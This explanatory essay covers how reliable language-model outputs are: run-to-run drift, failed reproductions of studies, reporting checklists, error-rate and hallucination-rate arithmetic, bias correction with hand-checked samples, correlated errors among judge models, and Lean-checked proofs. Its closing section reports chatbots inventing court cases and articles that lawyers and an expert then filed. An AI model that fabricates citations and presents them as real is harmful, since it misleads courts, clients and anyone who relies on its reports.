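*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found the same pattern in two older, smaller models. With GPT-4o mini at a temperature of zero, about 24% of outputs were distinct when the researchers repeated a prompt exactly, and 57% when they altered it.

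This sensitivity is harder to handle when there is no document to check the answer against. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a US federal appeals court considered whether an insurance policy covering "landscaping" applied to someone who had installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's garden. The court decided the case for a different reason, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, about asking ChatGPT whether such work was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes.

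Courts generally give words their ordinary meaning unless the context suggests a technical one. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains why a judge might consult a language model about that meaning. Dictionaries do not always match ordinary understanding, judges rarely explain why they chose one definition over another, and surveying the public for each case is impractical, whereas a model has learned from an enormous amount of everyday language. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters also argue that models would make judges more consistent and stop them from picking a convenient dictionary.

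A lawyer can easily try different prompts until one produces a convenient answer. "Is installing a ground-level trampoline landscaping?" and "Is installing a ground-level trampoline landscaping or construction?" concern the same policy, but only the second offers the model an alternative. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests models on many questions of ordinary meaning with controlled changes to the prompts, and concludes that training on huge amounts of text does not by itself prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning. It also cites earlier work showing that subtle edits to a prompt can steer a model's judgement.

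In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Judge Newsom asked three models what "physically restrained" means, ten times each, and reported that the answers varied a little but shared a common core. Because he always asked the same question, this showed that the answers were fairly repeatable but not that they were robust to changes in wording. A better test would also vary the wording. For example, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked two models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, 30 times each, and then did the same with five variants of every question. This design lets researchers compare the differences between wordings with the differences between runs.

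Even testing many wordings of the question would not settle what "landscaping" means. If 12 of 20 reasonable wordings produced a "yes", ordinary people might disagree about the word, or the model might be unstable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* objects that consulting a model assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. A judge could use a survey of ordinary speakers to check whether the model was right, but would then not need the model.

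### When the model changes or disappears

The same model can behave differently depending on where a user gets it. In Suzuki's tests, the full output of Claude Haiku 4.5 varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent answers within each day, but its answers to one or two prompts, depending on the route, changed overnight although its version name did not. A one-day test would not have detected this.

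Users of consumer services may not know which model answered. *Ask Again* (2026) sent repeated queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, usually finishing each set within minutes. In 101 of 1,200 sets, the reported model name changed between repeats, and Perplexity never reported a model name. OpenAI supplies a code called a system fingerprint that identifies the setup behind an answer. Baltes and colleagues note that users can detect a change from the fingerprint but can't use it to restore the earlier setup.

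Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun published research that used OpenAI's models. They started with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used those models and 18 appeared to supply the necessary code and data. Only five of the 18 worked well enough to run. The team ran these up to 30 times each, with a limit of $500 per study. They partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none.

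One of the five papers reported that models translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time on average. In 15 reruns, the team never got above 56%. The original authors had not stated which version of GPT-4 they used, so the team had to choose one, and nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to that choice.

Another study had found that adding certain information to prompts improved summaries of computer code. On the version of GPT-3.5 that the team used, the technique still slightly improved summaries of Java code but worsened those of Python and PHP code.

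A partly successful reproduction can also mean little. One study used models to find security flaws in code, and a team judged most of its results reproducible. But in one setup, the share of flagged code that was actually flawed ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. The original figure of about 75% falls within that range, but so would almost any plausible figure.

Missing files, a problem much older than language models, were the largest obstacle to running the 18 studies. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that providers had withdrawn some of them, which affected at least four studies. The team could often repair code or install an older version of a program, but it could not restore a withdrawn model.

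### What the reporting standards require

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, June 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM, which covers the behavioural and social sciences. A panel of 80 experts voted on each item, and the 14 items that won more than two-thirds of the votes became the core checklist. The guidelines for software engineering by Baltes and colleagues, revised in May 2026, separate what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do.

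| What researchers report | GUIDE-LLM | Baltes and colleagues | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date | Core | Must | Rerun the study while the provider still offers that version |
| Exact prompts | Core | Must, unless confidential | Rerun the study or try the prompts on another model |
| Code | Core, but "no" is an allowed answer | Should, where legally possible | Rerun the study, if the authors shared the code |
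| Saved prompts and outputs | Optional | Should; must in studies of people using commercial tools | Check the analysis and look for wrong labels |
| Results from another model | Optional | Should use an open model; must in benchmark studies | With an open model, rerun that part while copies exist |
| Human checks of the outputs | Core, but "no" is an allowed answer | Should, where no suitable reference data or measures exist | Judge how far to trust the labels |

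To rerun the economists' study, an outside researcher needs the contracts, the prompts, the code and a working copy of the model. The prompts and code can be published in full. The exact version name identifies a commercial model, but the study can't be rerun on that model after the provider withdraws it. Only the recommendation to include an open model addresses this problem. Baltes and colleagues require an open model in benchmark studies, which compare models on standard tasks. GUIDE-LLM has only an optional item on comparing models, which 48.8% of the panel wanted in the core. Neither standard makes confidential contracts available.

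Many of the other core items in GUIDE-LLM are only disclosures, such as funding, the handling of personal data, and how far a person supervised the model. These help readers decide how much to trust a study, but they don't enable anyone to rerun it. GUIDE-LLM's instructions describe completing every item as ideal but "not a prescriptive requirement", and a researcher can complete the checklist without sharing code or checking outputs.

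Saved transcripts of conversations with a model received 53 of 80 votes, one short of the number needed to make them core, and so became optional. Some experts later told the organisers informally that they had voted for items that apply to most studies and left out others they still considered valuable. That reasoning is weaker for a study whose data are a model's outputs, because if the provider withdraws the model, the saved outputs are the only remaining evidence of what it produced.

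Baltes and colleagues also ask researchers to repeat experiments, report the spread of the results and justify the number of repetitions. They warn that setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee reproducibility. For human validation, they recommend that two or three experts label items independently, discuss disagreements and revise their written rules until they agree closely. They do not accept agreement between models as a substitute, because models may share the same mistakes.

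There is little evidence yet on whether researchers follow either standard. Of the 85 papers from 2024 that Angermeir and colleagues examined, 35 supplied no code or data and eight did not name the model. The temperature was reported in 29 and the prompts in 50. These papers appeared before both standards, so they show only how much room there was for improvement. GUIDE-LLM's website lists four papers with completed checklists, and each has at least one author who helped to write the checklist.

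An older scheme gives reason to be cautious about checklists. The ACM awards badges to papers whose materials reviewers have examined. In Angermeir and colleagues' sample, about half of the papers with a "reusable" badge did not meet its requirements a year later. The team could not tell whether the reviewers had missed problems or the materials had stopped working.

### Whether archived outputs are enough

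Baltes and colleagues compare saved outputs to interview transcripts. A person may answer the same question differently two months later, and nobody rejects an interview study for that reason. Likewise, when research assistants label contracts by hand, later researchers use the saved labels without asking the assistants to redo them. By this reasoning, the economists need only archive their 5,000 labels.

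The argument is strong because generating the labels again would not show whether they are right. A critic who has the archived labels and the contracts can reread 200 contracts and count the mistakes, even if the model no longer exists.

Angermeir and colleagues reply that interviewers can rarely question the same people again in the same circumstances, whereas researchers who use language models face no such restriction. This is mostly true of open models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a saved copy. But once a provider withdraws a commercial model, querying it again is as hard as re-interviewing someone who has left the study.

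A better reply is that other people can reapply a human coding scheme. The economists' assistants might work from a rule such as "count a clause as exclusive only if it forbids buying the same goods from anyone else". Ten years later, new assistants could learn the rule, label the same contracts and measure how often they agree with the original team. They could also label contracts written after the first study ended.

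A prompt looks like a rule of this kind, but another model may apply it differently. In the astronomy pilot, the labels depended partly on the names of the categories. The prompting technique for summarising code worked on one version of a model and failed on another. Rules written for human assistants are incomplete too, because assistants also rely on training and unwritten shared habits. But researchers can recruit new assistants and measure how much these gaps affect the results, whereas nobody can rerun a commercial model after it is withdrawn.

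Archived outputs are therefore enough to support a claim about these 5,000 contracts, provided that critics can also read the contracts. They are not enough to show that the economists' method identifies exclusivity clauses in general, or to extend the trend to 2030. For those purposes, the economists could write a coding rule, have people apply it to a random sample of 200 contracts, and publish the rule with the model's labels. Another team could then apply the rule to new contracts, even if the model was no longer available.

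## Measured error rates and what they show

Once readers have labelled a random sample of 200 contracts, the economists can count how many of the model's labels were wrong. Suppose they find six errors, or 3%. This error rate depends on the task (finding exclusivity clauses), the population (this company's contracts), the reference for what is correct (the readers' labels) and the denominator (the 200 contracts in the sample). Changing any of these can change the rate, even with the same model.

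Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 contracts contain an exclusivity clause. The model marks 300 contracts as having one and is right about 200 of them, so it marks 100 wrongly and misses 50. Its error rate is 3% (150 of 5,000). But a third of the contracts it marked have no such clause (100 of 300), which matters to a lawyer relying on the marks, and it missed a fifth of the contracts that do have one (50 of 250), which matters to an auditor checking for completeness. A program that answered "no clause" every time would have an error rate of only 5%.

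An error rate also depends on the unit counted. If a model fills in ten cells for each of the retail chain's 1,200 leases and gets 240 cells wrong, its error rate is 2% per cell. If those mistakes fall in 240 different leases, one lease in five contains an error.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. For example, a model might read 97% of typed contracts correctly but only 70% of scanned ones, so the rate for typed contracts would be a poor estimate of its accuracy on scans. This is why the draft note to Rule 707 calls for validation in conditions similar to those of the case.

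### The denominator behind a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each one. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The 59% figure does not mean that more than half of what GPT-6.2 Astra writes is false.

The rates come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. So GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly and declined to answer most of the rest.

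The chance that a given answer is wrong also depends on how many questions the model gets right. Suppose a model with a 59% rate answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It guesses wrongly on about 12 of the other 20 and declines 8, so about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong (12 of 92). If it answers only 40 correctly, it guesses wrongly on about 35 of the other 60, and 47% of the answers it gives are wrong (35 of 75). For a model with a 4% rate, about 1% of answers would be wrong in the first case and 6% in the second.

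Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, has very different error rates depending on which questions are counted. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% and gave no full answer to the other 10%. Its error rate is about 22% of all questions, 24% of the questions it answered (22 of 90), or 69% of the questions it did not get right (22 of 32).

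Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is useful for finding out what a model does when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test to counter the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. But a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The questions are also difficult factual ones, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a model will misread a contract it is given.

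Other companies use the same name for different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version. Between the first copies and those from about two hours later, the hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the previous model's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2% and the 59% come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer version is thirty times worse.

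### What a clean sample shows

An auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen rows of the lease table and finds no errors can put a 95% upper bound of about 4.9% on the table's error rate, but cannot conclude that the table is free of errors. If a share p of the rows is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. A higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty.

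If a random sample of n rows contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the table's error rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 5% for 60 clean rows and about 1% for 300. In a table of 5,000 contracts, a clean sample of 60 is therefore compatible with up to about 250 errors. One error in the sample of 60 raises the bound to about 8%.

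The bound assumes that the checker notices every error and that the rows are independent draws. If a reviewer catches only half of the errors, checking 60 rows is equivalent to checking 30, and the bound doubles to about 10%. If an auditor checks ten cells in each of six leases and finds no errors, the sample has 60 clean cells but only six leases. An error that spoils a whole lease, such as an illegible scan, could still affect up to 39% of leases.

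### Errors that a random sample misses

A few big errors can cause a large loss even when the error rate is low. Suppose the model read $2 million as $20 million in four of the manufacturer's 5,000 contracts. The error rate is 0.08%, but the $400 million total is $72 million too high. A random sample of 60 contracts has less than a 5% chance of including any of the four.

The auditor could find these errors by checking every contract with a large recorded amount and sampling from the rest. Like the value threshold in the lease example, this would miss understated amounts, such as $20 million read as $2 million. To find those, the auditor needs information from outside the table, such as last year's payments to each supplier.

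Errors can also cluster. If the model misreads all 200 contracts written in Portuguese and no others, its overall error rate is 4%. A random sample of 60 contracts would miss the whole group about 9% of the time, and would typically include two or three of them, which a reviewer might dismiss as unrelated errors. The economists could still report that their labels are 96% accurate, but in a lawsuit over one of the Portuguese contracts, the label would certainly be wrong.

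The usual remedy is to divide the contracts into groups by language, age or subsidiary, and sample each group separately. Checking 60 contracts from a group and finding no errors gives an upper bound of 5% on that group's error rate. Ten groups would need 600 checks, and the method finds only the clusters of errors that someone thought to look for.

### Correcting a total with a hand-checked sample

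Researchers can often correct for a model's mistakes. Suppose a model labels 10,000 documents and marks 30% as positive, meaning they have the feature of interest. People then label a random sample of 400 and find 24 that the model wrongly marked positive and 8 that it wrongly marked negative. The model overcounted positives by 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 26%.

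This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates an average as follows:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The first sum covers all N documents, and f(x) is the model's label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The second sum covers only the n documents that people checked, and y is the human label. Here the formula gives 0.30 + (8 − 24)/400 = 0.26.

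The margin of error combines the variance of the model's average with the variance of the average difference between the human and model labels. The first is 0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000, or 0.000021. For the second, the difference is −1, 0 or 1 for each checked document, and the variance of those differences is 32/400 − 0.04², or 0.0784. Dividing by 400 gives 0.000196. The square root of the sum of the two variances is 0.0147, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.9 points.

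| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 26% | ± 4.3 points |
| Model's labels, corrected | 26% | ± 2.9 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error because the margin is calculated as if the model's labels were correct. Labelling a million documents would shrink the margin further but would not change the 4-point bias.

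*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains why the correction removes the bias. The model's average in the checked sample and its average over all the documents estimate the same quantity, so adding one and subtracting the other cancels out on average, however inaccurate the model is. The model's labels only make the estimate more precise. Without them, a margin of 2.9 points would take about 890 human labels instead of 400.

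The benefit disappears if the model makes too many errors. In this example, a model that mislabeled 20% of the documents would add more noise than it removed. A later version, PPI++, handles this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight. A weight of 0 uses the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The best weight here is about 0.74, which reduces the margin to 2.6 points.

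Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the correction to regressions, such as the economists' analysis of exclusivity clauses over time. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes it as a way to correct automated measurements when researchers select documents for human labelling with known probabilities. In its simplest form, DSL gives each document an adjusted label. This is the model's label f if nobody checked the document, and f + (y − f)/π if somebody did, where y is the human label and π is the document's chance of selection.

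With 400 of 10,000 documents checked, π is 0.04. A false positive found in the check gets an adjusted label of 1 − 25 = −24, a false negative gets 25, and every other document keeps the model's label. The values −24 and 25 make no sense as labels for single documents, but the adjusted labels average exactly 26%. The economists could use them in a regression on the contract's year. If the model overlooks more clauses in older contracts, the adjusted labels would correct the resulting false trend on average, provided people checked enough contracts from each period.

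Neither method identifies which labels are wrong. In the example, the model marked 120 of the 400 checked documents as positive, and 24 of those (one in five) were errors. A corrected average does not help a court decide about a particular unchecked document.

### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

A researcher who skips this correction can reach almost any conclusion by changing the model or the prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

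They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, for example to see whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

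The rate of wrong conclusions was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Deliberate manipulation was easy. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases, or 69.7% when only the seven best models were considered. Among the true differences, 68.3% could be reversed by at least one combination.

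The 31% is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and one for those where they did. Labels from GPT-4o, the best model by this measure, produced a false difference in 26.3% of the first group and missed or reversed a true one in 36.0% of the second. The average, 31.2%, is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong, because that also depends on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true. Random labels gave an average of 52.6%, and the smallest models did barely better.

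Some of the errors may not be due to the models. Error rates were highest near the threshold for statistical significance, where a different set of human labels might also have changed the result. The study treated the human labels as error-free, and more than half of its hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword instead of by information about the texts that a researcher would be more likely to study. The estimates were largely stable, however, when the analysis allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models are also old as of late 2026, so the 31% figure is weak evidence about current ones, although the study found no sign that improved models would eliminate the problem.

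With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. DSL and a similar correction greatly reduced false positives but missed many more real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels did. These results are compatible with the arithmetic above, where the model's labels helped because the model was wrong about only 8% of the documents. But they mean that a researcher cannot assume a correction will do better than the hand-checked sample alone.

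*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) explains why high accuracy does not prevent biased estimates. In its simulated study, a drug's true effect on a side effect was 1.0 on the regression's scale. When the labeller was 85% accurate and made mistakes at random, the estimate was 0.62. When the labeller was 93.6% accurate but missed more side effects among patients on the drug, the estimate was 0.37. When it was 93.8% accurate but missed more among the other patients, the estimate was 1.43. The two more accurate labellers distorted the estimate more because their mistakes were related to the treatment.

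Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. The original human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight models on the same essays all gave positive effects, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. In a second study, of economic news on Russian state television, results from some models supported the published finding and results from others suggested the opposite.

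One response is to make researchers choose everything in advance. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, works badly with language models because they can try the models privately first. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose committing to a procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

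Researchers used two tasks with no real effect to test whether a prompt or setting that produces a false effect on one model also does so on the next. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were AI-generated. In the other, models compared the calories in two days of food diaries that had no real difference on average. Prompts and settings that had produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. On a model that did not exist when the researchers registered their plan, six of seven such configurations failed to reproduce the false effect.

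The protocol still let through about a quarter of the false effects. This measure may overstate the protocol's success, because a diary result counted as false once a model chose the second day in 53% of cases, while statistical significance required 59%. A result that reached 53% by luck would often fall below it on the next model, whatever the protocol. Preregistration prevents only selection, and an honest researcher's single attempt can still be wrong, so the labels need checking against human ones. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) makes this check compulsory but leaves preregistration optional.

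### When the reference is wrong

All of these methods treat the human answer as correct. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions supplied by experts in each area. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. After checking with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each of these cases GPT-6 Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

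The researchers also found that the wording of two problems left a convention unspecified, so they widened the grading key to allow for this. They ran each agent only once, so another run might give a slightly different score. The remaining failure was on a problem that no agent solved, and its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

Errors in the reference matter more as models improve. Suppose a human reference is wrong on 2% of 1,000 items and the model never makes the same mistake. If the model is wrong on 20% of the items, there are about 220 disagreements, and the reference is at fault in 20 of them. If the model is wrong on 1%, there are about 30 disagreements, and the reference is at fault in two-thirds of them. Counting every disagreement as a model error in the second case would give an error rate of 3% instead of 1%.

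The same problem affects corrected estimates. If the people who checked the 400 documents had misread 8 of the 24 supposed false positives, the model would have overcounted by only 8, and the right estimate would be 28%, not 26%. *Toward Robust Reproducibility in LLM Annotation* (Cheng, 2024) lists an unreliable baseline as one of four sources of measurement error, alongside inconsistent guidelines. Some labelling questions have no clear answer. In two of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, which asked whether messages were polite, agreement between human labellers was 0.26 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

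Rechecking only the 32 disagreements would take little work, but it would favour the model. It would miss documents on which the model and the first reader had made the same mistake, so every correction would reduce the model's error count. A fairer check would also include some documents on which they agreed, and the second reader should not know which label came from the model.

### Why a second model is a weak check

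Having another model check the first costs much less than having a person do it. Whether the check is worth much depends on how often both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

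p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose 1,000 rents in a table are wrong and each model accepts 10% of them. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both models accept about 10 of the wrong rents. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept about 33.

Researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing a checker from a different developer, as is usually advised, helped little, and the checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to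 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

Shared errors have been common in other tests too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Part of the gap probably reflects questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing a more accurate model as a checker may not make the check more independent.

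Adding more models has limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the nine model judges was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with similar correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

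When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above the overall rate but far below the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and the dataset includes many items on which people disagree, so some of the unanimous "errors" may be mistakes in the reference answers.

A second model is most useful where it disagrees with the first, because a person can read those rows. The rows where the models agree need a separate check. If they agree on 4,800 of 5,000 contracts and a person finds no errors in a random 60 of those, up to about 5% of the 4,800, or 240 contracts, could still be wrong.

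## Claims that can be checked without trusting the model

An error rate helps people decide how far to trust outputs they cannot check one by one. Some claims need no such trust because they come with something anyone can test. If a model writes that 8,051 is 83 times 97, one multiplication confirms it, although finding the two factors takes some searching. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that online encryption depends on this difference, because multiplying the factors of a very large number is easy but finding them is hard. Once the multiplication confirms the answer, the model's error rate on other numbers doesn't affect this claim.

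A claim is independently checkable if a third party can test it without relying on the model that made it. The table lists checks from most to least conclusive.

| Claim | Check | What a successful check settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A program tests every step of a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what the prose means |
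| The result of a calculation | Redo it with ordinary software | The result follows from the inputs and the formula | Whether the inputs and the formula are right |
| A quotation or citation | Look up the source | The source exists and contains the words | Whether it supports the claim |
| A scientific prediction | Run an experiment | What happened in that experiment | Whether the same thing happens in other conditions |

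For example, a borrower receives $10,000 and repays $4,000 at the end of each of three years, and a model gives the interest rate as 9.7%. Finding the rate takes trial and error, but checking it takes a minute. At 9.7%, the three payments are worth $3,646, $3,324 and $3,030 today, which add up to $10,000. This check would not reveal that the model had overlooked a $300 fee in the loan agreement.

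### A proof checked in Lean

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a whole number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The author then states the theorem that if a and b are even, so is a + b. In the proof, the author writes a as r + r and b as s + s, and gives r + s as the k for a + b. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s) under the rules of addition. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

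The kernel does not check whether the definition matches what people mean by "even". If the definition had allowed k to be a fraction, every whole number would count as even, because 7 = 3.5 + 3.5. Lean would still accept a valid proof, but the theorem would be worthless.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November 2026 use the same procedure on a far larger scale. They concern the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no quick method exists for the permanent.

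A circuit is a sequence of additions and multiplications that starts from the table's entries and from constants. The conjecture is that for every power k, there is a table size n at which every circuit for the permanent needs more than nᵏ operations. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post by a complexity theorist, gives the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit needs at least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant, and OpenAI's proof gives the same form of bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, because nᵏ equals e^(k log n), and both (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) eventually outgrow any fixed multiple of log n.

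Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages and its Lean text to 73,000 lines, while OpenAI's Lean text has 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nobody has to read those lines to know that the steps are valid. Someone who doubts a proof can do the following:

1. Download the text and run Lean on it. This takes no access to Claude or GPT, and it will still work after both companies have retired the models.
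2. Ask Lean to list the assumptions behind the final theorem. Authors can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and the list will show it.
3. Read the final theorem and every definition it uses, and compare them with Valiant's conjecture.

The last step needs a person who knows the subject, though Lean catches some mistakes in the statement by itself. For example, when addition and subtraction are the same operation, as in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. If the author forgot to exclude that case, the statement would be false and Lean would accept no proof of it.

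Lean does not detect mistakes that make a formal statement weaker than intended. If the definition of a circuit allowed only positive constants, the theorem would resemble one that Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982, and Lean would still accept it. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the Lean version as well as the proof and the paper, so the formal statement is itself a model's output. But an expert can read it directly, and definitions are usually a small part of the text. Readers can also compare the two companies' statements.

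Aaronson considers Lean's certification well beyond what a journal would normally demand, but expects people to attack the proofs by pointing to unused Lean code or small differences between the Lean text and the prose. Unused code doesn't affect the theorem. A difference matters if it is in the final statement or a definition. If it is in the argument, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the prose is relying on something Lean has not checked.

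Checking that a proof is correct does not give anyone an understanding of it. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, discusses OpenAI's proof of the stronger version in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because of a reported Lean version, but still needs time to digest it. People can use the theorem without doing that work, but they need to do it if they hope to extend the method.

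When an argument has no formal version, specialists have to check it. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, whose main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra. The three human authors verified the argument and then simplified it. Readers depend on the authors' care, as they would with any other paper.

### Citations that nobody looked up

A citation is much easier to check than a theorem. At two minutes per case, a lawyer can look up all 30 cases in a brief in an hour, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Yet in 2023 two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge sanctioned them and wrote that a made-up opinion does not count as existing law.

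Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents. Hicks reports that by November 2026 it held more than 2,000 decisions from courts around the world, most of them involving litigants without lawyers. The database tracks decisions (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), so it includes a false citation only when somebody noticed it and a court wrote about it. The number of false citations in filings must therefore be higher. The count also doesn't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

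Counts for a single country depend on what the counter includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 cases by late October, some of them only suspected. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau's count also includes other problems with AI tools, such as witness statements written by a model.

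Lawyers, like people who represent themselves, sometimes rely on cases that AI invented. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. A senior prosecutor also cited a case that did not exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian as saying it understands that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search.

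In the federal case *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes in election campaigns. The state submitted an expert declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting and believed that it had treated his note to add a citation as a request to supply one. He stood by his opinions and asked to file a corrected version, but the judge refused and excluded the declaration.

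A judge can verify few of an expert's statements directly and has to take the rest on the expert's word. The false citations in Hancock's declaration were easy to check, and they gave the judge reason to doubt his care with the claims that were harder to check. The judge did not find that Hancock was wrong about deepfakes, and correct citations would not have made the declaration's substance any truer.

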